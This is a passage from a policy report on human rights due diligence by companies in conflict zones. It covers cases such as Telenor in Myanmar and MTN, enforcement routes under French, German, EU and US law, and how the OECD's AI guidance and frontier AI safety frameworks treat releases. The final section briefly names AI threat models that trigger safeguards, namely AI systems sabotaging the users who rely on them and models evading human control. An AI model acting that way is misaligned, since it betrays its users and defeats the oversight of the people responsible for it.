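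Ericsson had finished that investigation in 2019. In December of that year it agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle US charges of bribery in other countries, and promised to disclose further evidence of wrongdoing. The US Department of Justice later found that Ericsson had withheld information about those older cases and had not promptly reported what it knew about Iraq. In March 2023 Ericsson pleaded guilty to the original bribery charges and paid a further $206.7 million. The 2023 penalty was for breaking the agreement, not for funding an armed group as in Lafarge's case.

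MTN, a South African phone company, was operating in several war zones when it announced in 2020 that it would leave the Middle East. It abandoned its Syrian business in August 2021, after a court had placed the business under a guardian, and left Yemen that November. It later sold its Afghan business for about $35 million to M1 Group, an MTN shareholder. Few companies are willing to buy a phone network in a war, so a seller that delays its exit may have little choice about who gets its customers' data.

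In December 2019 relatives of Americans killed or wounded in Afghanistan sued MTN and several other companies under the US Anti-Terrorism Act. They alleged that MTN paid the Taliban protection money and switched off its towers at night at the Taliban's request, which made it harder for villagers to report the fighters' movements. MTN denied breaking the law. SOMO cited two lawsuits against MTN in its 2021 complaint because M1, which was about to take over Telenor's customers, held 6.44 per cent of MTN's shares. In August 2025 MTN disclosed that a US grand jury was investigating its former Afghan business and its stake in an Iranian phone company.

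The allegation about the towers also concerns a shutdown demanded by an armed group, which guidance on government demands barely addresses. An armed group has no legal process for a company to insist on, and it can blow up the towers if the company refuses.

### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the main attempt to give technology companies a common way to respond to government demands. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. By then, Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information about Shi Tao, a journalist who received a ten-year prison sentence in 2005, and members of the US Congress had attacked American internet companies for their conduct in China. Telenor and six other telecoms companies joined the GNI in 2017.

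GNI's principles cover freedom of expression and privacy. When a government asks for data or orders a company to block something, the company should ask for the demand in writing, with its legal basis and the name of the responsible official. It should read the demand as narrowly as it can and hand over no more than the law requires. If the demand looks unlawful, it should consider going to court. Companies should also assess the risks of storing personal data in a country, the advice that mattered most in Myanmar.

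Most of these measures work only where officials respect their own law. After the coup, the junta rewrote the law and backed its requests with threats, so even a written, narrow and legal demand could lead to someone being hanged.

Every few years, each member company picks an independent assessor from those GNI has accredited. The assessor reviews the company's policies, interviews staff and studies a selection of real cases, such as a request for a user's data or an order to shut down a network. The assessor's report goes to GNI's board, which includes companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. The board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and is improving over time.

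The public sees much less, because GNI's report on each round of assessments gives only a short account of each company and describes some of the cases, often without names. The full assessments stay confidential, and a company may withhold material from its assessor for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets. People whose data a company disclosed generally cannot find out whether anyone examined their case.

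GNI defends the secrecy by arguing that companies would not show their critics real government demands if they expected to read about them in the press. The argument has some merit, and in some countries publication could endanger staff. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, left GNI in 2013 because it no longer believed that member companies could speak frankly about US government surveillance, even in private.

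GNI's 2018–2019 assessment round covered eleven companies, including Telenor, and its board found that all of them were making good-faith efforts. That was probably fair to Telenor's procedures. Less than a year after GNI published the finding, the army took over in Myanmar, where Telenor had a large store of customer data and no exit plan. A favourable assessment of a company's procedures is weak evidence of how they will hold up under military pressure.

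### A toolkit for technology companies

In 2022 BSR and JustPeace Labs, a technology and peacebuilding non-profit, published *Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for ICT Companies*, a toolkit for human rights staff at technology companies. It adapts heightened due diligence to companies whose products can shape a conflict in a country where they have no office. A company first identifies which of its markets are in conflict or at high risk of it, then assesses how its products and data could affect the people there.

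This addresses a gap in GNI's approach, which starts from a government's demand, when the company may already have collected the data. A conflict analysis can begin earlier and include threats from armed groups as well as governments. Like GNI's principles, the toolkit is voluntary.

An early analysis can also be wrong, as BSR's optimism about Myanmar was. Many informed people shared that optimism, so a better method might not have changed the forecast. But it could have led Telenor to plan for the forecast being wrong.

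## Who can enforce due diligence in conflict zones, and does enforcement work?

Several bodies can enforce some form of due diligence on companies in conflict zones, but none has a strong record. Government complaints offices can examine what a multinational did in a war but can't make it pay anyone. US courts could award damages until the Supreme Court closed the main route in June 2026. The European Union has adopted a law with large fines, but it will not apply until July 2029 and leaves out most of what customers do with a product.

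Criminal courts can also punish companies, but the charges in the Lafarge and Lundin cases concern what managers knew and did, not whether the company followed a due diligence process.

| Route | Trigger | Who can start a case | Sanction | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Contact Points | Alleged breach of the OECD Guidelines | Anyone with a legitimate interest, including campaign groups | Nothing binding; mediation and a public statement | Some agreements, few with compensation |
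| French vigilance law | An inadequate vigilance plan, or harm that a proper plan would have prevented | Anyone with legal standing, after three months' notice | Court order, periodic penalty, damages | La Poste had to improve its plan |
| German supply chain law | Breach of listed due diligence duties | The regulator, alone or after a complaint | Fines, exclusion from public contracts | The government has cut back enforcement |
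| EU directive | Breach of due diligence duties | National regulators; victims where national law allows | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, damages | None before July 2029 |
| US civil suits | Harm covered by a particular statute, state law or foreign law | Victims | Damages | Some large payments; most Alien Tort Statute claims ended in 2026 |
| Norway's sovereign fund | Unacceptable risk of contributing to serious abuse | The fund's ethics council | Sale of the fund's shares | Caterpillar excluded in 2025; new exclusions then suspended |

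### Complaints to National Contact Points

A National Contact Point first decides whether a complaint merits examination, and if so it offers mediation. If the company refuses or the talks fail, the office publishes a statement with recommendations. Some offices also say whether the company breached the Guidelines. None can force a company to take part, hand over documents or pay.

According to the OECD, roughly a third of the complaints that these offices accepted in the 2010s ended in agreement. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, applied a stricter test to 250 complaints from 2000 to 2015. It found that 14 per cent led to some remedy and 1 per cent directly improved conditions for the victims. Both sets of figures can be right, because the offices reject many complaints and an agreement may contain only a promise to write a better policy.

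One of the few agreements to include payment concerned wartime dismissals. Heineken's subsidiary in the Democratic Republic of the Congo dismissed workers in Bukavu between 1999 and 2003, when rebels controlled the area. Former workers complained to the Dutch office in 2015 on behalf of 168 people. In 2017 Heineken agreed to compensate them, reportedly with more than €1 million, and to write a policy on operating in conflict-affected countries.

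Heineken was willing to negotiate, and the dismissed workers were a small group it could identify. Telenor, by contrast, had millions of former customers in Myanmar, many of whom could not safely come forward. Mediation is likely to work least well for technology companies, whose products can affect far more people than a brewery employs.

### France's duty of vigilance

France's law of March 2017 covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" that maps the risks of severe harm from its own activities and those of its subsidiaries, subcontractors and regular suppliers. The plan must also set out how the company assesses those partners, prevents harm, receives warnings and checks its results.

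Anyone with legal standing can send the company a formal notice. If it has not complied after three months, they can ask a court to order compliance, with a penalty for each day of delay. Victims can also sue for damages, but they must prove that a proper plan would have prevented the harm. Parliament had also wanted fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them out because the duties were too vague to justify a punishment.

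The best-known judgment concerns La Poste, France's national postal company, whose subcontractors had allegedly employed undocumented migrants. In December 2023 a Paris court found the company's map of risks too general to show which activities needed attention first. It ordered La Poste to draw up one that did, use it to assess subcontractors, consult the unions about its warning system and publish a real account of its monitoring. But the court refused to order the specific protections a union had asked for. An appeal court upheld the judgment in June 2025.

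Other claims have failed or been delayed on procedural grounds. Campaigners sued TotalEnergies in 2019 over an oil project in Uganda and Tanzania, and more than three years later a judge ruled their claim inadmissible, partly because it had changed too much since the formal notice. In June 2024 the Paris appeal court was less strict about such notices and allowed cases against TotalEnergies and the power company EDF to proceed. None of these cases was about a war, so they give little indication of how a French judge would assess a conflict analysis.

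### Germany's shrinking supply chain law

Germany relies on a regulator instead. Its supply chain law took effect in 2023 and now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, known as BAFA, can fine the largest companies up to 2 per cent of their turnover. The law does not give victims a new right to claim damages.

The German government has been dismantling parts of this system. Its amendment bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (Bundestag), removes the duty to report but keeps the duty to document. Fines would remain mainly for failing to prevent or stop human rights harm and for having no adequate complaints procedure, according to the legal publisher R&W (2025). *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*, from the national chamber of commerce DIHK, stresses that the basic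 due diligence duties stay in place.

The government relaxed enforcement without waiting for parliament to pass the bill. Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026) reports that the economy ministry told BAFA in September 2025 to pursue only "serious" violations. The online form that companies had to use for their annual reports has been out of service since 7 November 2025. The Bundestag debated the bill in January 2026. CorA-Netzwerk's *Keine Abschwächung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes (LkSG)* (2026) shows that a campaign network was still lobbying to stop the bill on 29 June 2026.

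Days later the governing parties agreed to go further, so that only a few large companies would still have to comply. The headline of *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) puts the number at about 150. In August, ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported that the ministry was systematically weakening BAFA's checks.

The EU directive will require Germany to strengthen its law in other ways. *The Implementation of the EU Supply Chain Directive* (Brunk, 2026), a legal opinion, finds that the law needs significant changes, including a longer list of protected rights. According to KPMG Law's *Supply Chain Act reporting obligation no longer applies sanctions reduced*, the directive adds protections against torture, threats to liberty and security, and interference with privacy. German law already covers abuse by security guards a company hires, but the additions matter for a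 company whose product helps a government find and arrest people.

### The EU directive after its amendment

The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back in February 2026. The consolidated text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover. It applies to non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU, regardless of how many people they employ. Companies must meet these thresholds two years in a row. Some franchise and licensing businesses qualify at lower turnover. The 2024 version set the main turnover threshold at €450 million.

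Member states must pass the necessary laws by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029. The rules on public reporting apply to financial years from January 2030.

Each country must appoint an independent regulator with power to investigate, order a company to stop a breach, and impose interim measures if severe and irreparable harm is imminent. Anyone can send the regulator a "substantiated concern", which it must assess, giving reasons for its conclusion. A person with a legitimate interest can challenge that conclusion in court, which no complainant can do with most National Contact Points. Countries must set the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is €45 million for a company just above the turnover threshold.

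**Civil liability.** The 2024 version of the CSDDD required every member state to let victims sue for damages under a common EU rule. The amendment removed that rule, so whether a company is liable now depends on national law. If it is liable, the victim has a right to full compensation, has at least five years to sue, and can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSDDD weakened by omnibus corporate lobbying* reports a warning from the campaign group Global Witness that differences between countries may leave victims facing uncertainty.

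The amendment also deleted a provision that made the EU's liability rules apply even when foreign law governed a claim. European courts usually apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. A family suing over a killing in a war zone may therefore have to rely on the law of a country whose courts have collapsed or whose government was responsible for the killing.

**Customers.** The directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". That chain includes suppliers but, on the sales side, only partners who distribute, transport or store a product for the company. It excludes a buyer's use of the product. If a company sells surveillance equipment to an army that uses it to hunt dissidents, the directive's duties concerning business partners do not cover the army's conduct. For products under export controls, the chain also excludes distribution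 once a government has authorised the export.

A claimant might get around this gap by arguing that designing and selling a dangerous product is the company's own conduct, whatever the customer does later. The directive requires a company to deal with harm from its own operations and to change its "design and distribution practices" where necessary. The argument is reasonable, but the legislature drew the customer boundary deliberately, and a court might well reject an argument that would leave that boundary with little effect. The UN Guiding Principles have no such boundary, since under them a company can be directly linked to a harm through a customer.

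**Conflict areas.** The directive's substantive duties include no separate process for conflict. Only recital 42 mentions it, in the explanatory introduction, which helps courts interpret the text but creates no duties of its own. In the Council of the EU (2024) text, the recital says that abuses are more likely and more severe in conflict-affected areas, and that companies should adapt their codes of conduct and processes to these areas, consistently with humanitarian law. The Commission must issue guidance on the risks of such areas by 26 July 2027, and the recital says this guidance should take into account UNDP's guide to heightened due diligence.

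*CAHRAs and Risk Prioritization under EU Sustainability Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe and the consultancy Trustworks Global, points out that the directive does not automatically make conflict areas a priority. It argues that companies will have to prioritise them anyway because the worst abuses happen there. For instance, 21 of the 30 countries where forced labour is most prevalent are affected by conflict. The argument probably holds for forced labour, but it doesn't follow that a company must examine its own effect on the conflict, which is what distinguishes heightened due diligence. The directive defines a human rights impact by a list of rights and treaties that omits the Geneva Conventions. A hiring policy that sets two communities against each other might infringe nothing on the list until violence breaks out.

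If a company cannot stop a business partner's severe abuse by other means, it must avoid new business with the partner, suspend the relationship where the contract allows, and adopt a stronger action plan if it has a reasonable prospect of success. The company may stay if suspension would do manifestly more severe harm than the abuse, but it must be ready to justify that decision to the regulator. These rules turn part of the standard for responsible exit into law. They also partly address the concern raised in *The Unintended Consequences of the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, which warned that the 2024 version might cause companies to rush out of conflict areas, as electronics companies had left eastern Congo.

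### American lawsuits after Cisco v. Doe

The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners bring civil claims in US federal courts for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". Lawyers rarely used it until 1980, when an appeals court allowed foreign plaintiffs to sue over torture. It then became the main way for victims of abuse abroad to sue in the United States. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said judges could recognise a few new claims under modern international law if the rule violated was specific and widely accepted.

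The Court then repeatedly narrowed the claims allowed under the Alien Tort Statute. In 2013 it ruled out most claims about conduct abroad, in 2018 it ruled out all claims against foreign companies, and in 2021 it required substantial conduct in the United States (Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026)). An American technology company that designed its product in California was among the few defendants that plaintiffs could still sue.

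Cisco was such a defendant. In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, accused it of developing customised software called "Golden Shield" at its California offices and selling it to the Chinese authorities. The plaintiffs said the authorities used it to identify, arrest and torture thousands of believers (Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026)). No court ever tried those allegations, because the parties spent fifteen years litigating whether the law permitted such a claim.

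On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new claims for violations of international norms. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's two main reasons were that such claims nearly always affect foreign policy and that the Constitution leaves it to Congress to decide who may sue. The Court left untouched only claims for piracy, offences against ambassadors and breaches of safe conduct, the three wrongs that lawyers had in mind in 1789.

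One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the act does not cover people who only help a torturer. This second ruling may matter just as much for technology suppliers, because they are normally accused only of helping.

The Cisco ruling affected a war case within weeks. In 2024 a jury had ordered CACI, an American military contractor, to pay $42 million to three former prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026, calling the defendants "modern-day pirates". After Cisco, the plaintiffs argued that their claim resembled piracy, but the court threw the case out on 28 August (Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026)). In a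 separate opinion, Judge Quattlebaum wrote that he had doubted the court's jurisdiction even before Cisco (Fourth Circuit, 2026).

Before 2026, the threat of such suits probably influenced companies somewhat, although plaintiffs rarely won at trial. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* notes that some cases led to multimillion-dollar payments and describes the ruling as removing a potential deterrent.

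Victims can still use other laws, including statutes on terrorism and trafficking, state law, and the law of the country where the harm occurred. Cisco's opponents are now arguing over whether state-law claims can continue in the same federal case, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026). Steptoe's *Risk & Resilience Quarterly* (2026) cites two recent jury verdicts as another possible route. One was against the fruit company Chiquita, which had paid Colombian paramilitaries, and the other was against the bank BNP Paribas, which had served Sudan's government. Both companies had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the same conduct. This gave the plaintiffs a great deal of evidence, so a supplier that no prosecutor has investigated would be much harder to sue.

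### Money as a sanction

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, can sell its shares in a company if there is an unacceptable risk that the company contributes to serious abuses in war. An independent ethics council investigates and advises the central bank, which decides. The fund does not need to prove a crime or find a victim willing to sue. It can also consider how customers use the company's products, which the EU directive largely doesn't cover.

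In August 2025 the fund excluded Caterpillar, the American machinery maker, because Israeli authorities were using its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully. The ethics council found that Caterpillar had done nothing to prevent this. The fund's stake was worth about $2 billion, but that was only a little over 1 per cent of the company, and other investors could buy the shares. Exclusion embarrasses a company and may prompt other funds to do the same, but it does not compensate the people who were harmed.

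Enforcement also depends on politics. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while a commission reviewed the rules. The government feared that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, which made up a large part of the fund's value. An investor can threaten to divest from a bulldozer maker much more easily than from companies on which its own returns depend.

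Governments can also attach conditions to the support they give companies. Under an OECD recommendation, export credit agencies, which lend to or insure exporters, should screen projects for severe human rights risks. The recommendation covers credit of two years or more and excludes military equipment. Canada has tied public support to the complaints process, and in 2015 it withdrew its trade support from China Gold International after the company refused to take part in a case about a mine in Tibet.

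Procurement could have more influence over companies that sell to governments. The EU directive allows public buyers to consider due diligence when they award a contract, but does not require them to. The German law can bar a company from public contracts for up to three years after a large enough fine, but this is a weak deterrent if BAFA seldom imposes such fines.

### Do these laws reward paperwork?

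Critics say that due diligence laws reward companies for producing plans, contract clauses and audits, whether or not anyone is safer. Years of conflict minerals reports support this criticism, because buyers learned little from them about which mines funded militias. The La Poste judgment also supports it, because the court corrected the company's plan but let the company choose the protections. *The Unintended Consequences* adds that the costs may be prohibitive for small suppliers.

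Defenders reply that these laws impose a duty of conduct. A court cannot fairly punish a company because a war continued, but it can decide whether the company took the steps the danger called for. Judges routinely do this with doctors, who are liable for careless treatment but not for every death. The EU directive likewise requires companies to take reasonably available measures that are "capable of achieving the objectives of due diligence" and proportionate to the severity and likelihood of the harm.

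The defenders are right that courts can judge conduct. The Norwegian contact point did so in the Telenor case although it could not demand documents, and a regulator applying the directive would have much better access to the evidence. The French court had less evidence about conduct because it examined the published plan that the union had mainly challenged.

But companies can still reduce a duty of conduct to paperwork. Under the directive, a company can't be penalized for continuing to deal with an abusive partner as long as its improved action plan has a reasonable chance of success, so a well-written plan could protect it for a long time. However, using auditors or standard contract clauses does not protect a company from liability, so a regulator can look beyond the documents if it is willing to.

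Germany's reform shows that removing paperwork does not necessarily make a law more effective. Companies would save some effort, but they would still have to keep records, which is much of the work. As R&W observes, BAFA would no longer have reports to check, so it would lose a routine way to find companies that are doing badly.

The amended EU directive goes in a similar direction by requiring companies to reassess their measures at least every five years, rather than every twelve months as in the 2024 text. Companies must still reassess sooner if new risks appear, which would certainly include the outbreak of a war. But a company with no annual review may miss the warning signs before a war, when heightened due diligence is most useful.

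### Has anyone enforced the heightened standard itself?

None of the leading court judgments depended on whether a company had analysed a conflict properly. The French cases concerned ordinary vigilance, and the American ones whether victims could sue or whether a company had assisted abuse.

The Telenor statement comes closest, because it faulted the company's planning for a possible coup, but it did not settle what the Guidelines strictly required at the time. The OECD added an explicit expectation of enhanced due diligence in armed conflict only in 2023, so contact points should have a clearer standard for complaints about later conduct.

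Norway's sovereign wealth fund considers what a company has done to prevent abuse in a war when deciding whether to own the company's shares, but its decisions bind nobody else.

The first binding test may come from the EU directive after July 2029. If the Commission's guidance follows UNDP's closely, a regulator could treat a missing conflict analysis as evidence that a company had not taken appropriate measures. The company could answer that the guidance is not law and that the directive does not mention such an analysis. A court would then have to decide how much legal weight to give a recital in the directive.

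## What do responsible-business standards and AI companies' own policies ask before a release?

Under the main business standard for AI, developers should consider who will use a model and where. The leading developers' own safety policies depend mostly on what the model can do. Neither requires a developer to analyse a conflict before releasing a model.

### What the OECD asks of developers

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026. It applies the six steps of ordinary due diligence to companies that build AI systems, supply the data, chips, cloud computing or money for them, or use AI in their own business. In *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Petterson calls it the only government-backed framework that covers this whole chain. The guidance is voluntary, but National Contact Points can draw on it when they judge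 a complaint against an AI company.

A developer begins with a broad search for risks. It keeps a register of its AI systems and considers what each one is for, how well it works, who will use it, and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It also considers location. The OECD's examples of risky settings are conflict zones and areas with high corruption or with human rights or labour abuses. Studying every system in depth may not be feasible, so the OECD suggests a short questionnaire for each new system and a closer look at any that seem dangerous.

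The OECD lists uses that existing AI rules treat as high-risk, including the development of chemical or nuclear weapons, policing, border control and exam scoring. The list omits use by armed forces, which is strange given that it includes exam scoring.

Companies should screen sales in a similar way, by setting criteria that flag risky sales and investigating each flagged sale before approving it. They should also train sales staff to consider how buyers might use the product. The OECD suggests that some companies could add these steps to their existing checks for export controls and sanctions. That would save effort, though some dangerous customers may not be on any sanctions list.

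The OECD gives an example of a seller contributing to harm caused by its customer. A company sells software that monitors workers for fatigue and negative remarks. The buyer, which has reportedly been in trouble for union-busting, uses it to find and dismiss union organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause it, the product lacked safeguards, and the buyer's record made abuse more likely. If a university buys the same software for a study of productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not substantially facilitated the abuse.

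A developer that supplies a general-purpose chatbot to an army with a record of atrocities falls somewhere between these cases, because the product's intended use is harmless despite the customer's record. The OECD has no example of this combination, which is the one a frontier developer is most likely to face.

### Releasing, stopping and leaving

The OECD suggests releasing a system gradually, widening access as evidence about risks emerges. A developer can collect information about customers' identities, restrict some features, limit how much a user can generate in an hour, or refuse certain customers. Before release, it should write a response plan setting out what would trigger a correction, who is on the response team, who decides, and whether the plan is binding.

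The strongest recommendation in the guidance is that if severe harm is occurring, or significant harm is imminent, the developer should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk. The developer should also set a high bar for bringing the system back. The recommendation to stop is hard to apply to a popular model, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is probably involved in a severe harm somewhere most weeks, and no developer will withdraw it each time. The developer still has to decide how much harm, and how close a connection to it, would justify stopping.

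A developer that has already sold a system can pressure the buyer by withholding updates, customer support or the servers the system runs on. This works well for hosted access, but a developer that has released a model's weights has little to withhold except the next version.

The OECD also covers countries whose laws conflict with human rights. A developer should make its commitment to human rights clear and, ideally, negotiate on that basis before deployment. If the law changes later, the developer should encourage the government to meet its human rights obligations. It should avoid helping to unjustly prosecute human rights defenders or repress peaceful protest, and it should consider staying out of the country or leaving.

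The advice to negotiate early fits Telenor's experience in Myanmar, where the company had most of its leverage before it entered. But the OECD also says that obeying domestic law is a company's first obligation. A developer lawfully ordered to hand over a dissident's conversations therefore has no clear answer, unless it is willing to leave. Leaving is easier for a developer with no staff or servers in the country than it was for Telenor, which had a national phone network.

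The OECD recommends that companies that cannot check everyone they deal with concentrate on "control points", where a few firms have relationships with many others. It names chip makers, the largest online platforms and the makers of foundation models, on which other companies build their products. Auditors of conflict minerals focused on smelters for the same reason. But an auditor at a smelter is looking for harm that happened before the ore arrived, while most harm from a model happens after it leaves the developer. A check on the developer can therefore show how it screens its customers, but much less about what those customers did.

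### No heightened tier

The OECD's guidance on AI has no separate, more demanding process for conflict. It mentions conflict zones once, as an example in a list. It has no step in which a developer finds out who is fighting or considers how a release might affect the fighting. The questionnaire and the flagged sales come closest to a heightened tier, but they lead only to more of the ordinary process.

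The expectation of heightened due diligence still applies to AI developers indirectly. The AI guidance is meant to help companies follow the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which since 2023 have called for enhanced due diligence in armed conflict. A developer's compliance team could easily miss this if it read only the AI guidance.

OECD Watch, which lobbied over the text for two years, finds the guidance useful but disappointing. It objects that the guidance does not describe the many harms AI can do and give examples, or name governments as users and potential misusers of AI in repressive regimes. Petterson reports that the OECD's trade union committee made a similar complaint about the missing harms. The OECD left the harms out on purpose. It calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and wants the text to stay current as people learn more about AI.

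OECD Watch's complaint about governments has some basis, because all of the OECD's worked examples of who is to blame for a harm involve companies or a university, and none involves a government customer. But the complaint is slightly unfair, because the OECD does mention police and intelligence agencies as users and discusses the repression of protest. An online tool that the OECD planned for mid-2026, and intends to update as research appears, could fill the gap in the examples.

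The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reported in 2025 on how governments and companies buy and deploy AI, so its advice is mostly for customers. The UN's B-Tech Project has applied the Guiding Principles to generative AI, and its work is more directly useful to developers.

### What triggers a safeguard in a frontier safety framework

AI developers have also written their own rules. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, and the first common element it describes is a set of capability thresholds. The three policies considered here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

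AI companies' policies work in much the same way. The developer imagines a disaster, such as a terrorist group releasing a pathogen, and works out what abilities a model would need to make it more likely. It then tests each new model for those abilities. If the model has them, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. The safeguards may include training the model to refuse certain requests, screening questions and answers with filters, monitoring accounts, and protecting the weights from theft.

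| Developer | Abilities that trigger safeguards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily; automating research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Helping to make biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; speeding up AI research | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision |
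| Google DeepMind | Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; manipulating people; speeding up AI research; evading human control | An "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not name |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use two levels. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives someone with only basic training real help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. At the "Critical" level, where a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. Google DeepMind's upper level requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In 2026 it added a lower level for harm that would be significant but not severe.

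The bar for inclusion is very high. By "severe harm", OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The danger must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have done the same thing, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools available in about 2021. Most wartime abuse of AI would fail one test or the other. An army that uses a model to sort through lists of suspects is doing something armies have always done, only faster and more cheaply. (The reference to cost might bring some of this back in, but the thousands of victims would still be missing in most cases.)

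OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria. The company now deals with political manipulation through rules for users and investigations of misuse.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower threshold for harm than the older framework, covering the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also brings back manipulation, including election interference and influence operations, although OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often work better for these risks than testing beforehand. This is an improvement for people in conflict zones, but the "single incident" wording could exclude harm spread across many attacks. If a model helped a militia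 kill ten people in each of twenty villages, OpenAI could treat that as twenty incidents, each below the threshold. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on the setting as well as on ability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies and later in governments. However, it addresses the danger that the AI will sabotage its users, so a government's use of an obedient AI against its own citizens would not meet it.

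### Who decides, and what counts as safe enough

All three companies make the release decision themselves, as companies do in human rights due diligence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive appoints its members and can decide without it. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model much more capable than those it has already assessed. An outside body must review the report if a model can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also ask for a review. About once a year, a third party examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not assess the quality of the results.

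The frameworks provide for advice from outside experts, but they give no role to the people a release might harm and do not specify what remedy those people could claim afterwards. This supports the OECD's view that existing AI frameworks are generally weak on consultation and remedy.

The companies also take their competitors into account. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a list of measures it plans to take itself and a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve any decision to proceed that rests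 largely on the risk other developers' models already pose.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers whether similar models with weaker protections are already public.

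Human rights due diligence has no such allowance. A company that buys tin from a militia's mine is no less involved because its competitors buy there too. The argument that competitors are doing the same is stronger for AI, because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equivalent for free. But every developer can make that argument about the others, and then none of them has to stop.

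The two approaches also treat benefits differently. Anthropic explains in its risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Under the UN Guiding Principles, good works do not offset harm to people's rights. The OECD's AI guidance falls in between, since it lets a company weigh a system's benefits when choosing how to reduce a risk.

### Does the place or the customer matter?

None of the thresholds in the three frameworks depends on the country where people will use the model, so a model with the same test results needs the same safeguards in Norway and in Sudan.

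The form of a release affects how companies review it. When OpenAI plans to publish an existing model's weights or let customers retrain it, it reviews the model again if the earlier review no longer fits. Google DeepMind regards a small, private deployment as less risky than a public one, and may skip the full tests when it gives a model to a few trusted testers. It also considers how often people have tried to misuse similar models, which could in principle include misuse in a war.

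AI companies consider who the customer is mainly when that customer wants more than the standard product. Under "trust-based access", OpenAI can limit its most powerful capabilities to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website an October 2024 plan for an "enhanced due diligence" process for partners who need it to adjust its usual safeguards, such as safety testers. Anthropic would use it to check whether these partners are trustworthy and their purpose is beneficial, so it differs from heightened human rights due diligence despite the similar name. An interior ministry that wanted only the standard version would not need to go through it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with a policy about catastrophic risk.

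Companies address where their models are used, and by whom, in other documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish lists of the countries where their services are available. These lists are crude, because a country is either on the list or not, and its status may depend more on sanctions, local regulation or business plans than on danger to the people who live there. If war breaks out in a listed country, the service stays available until the company decides otherwise.

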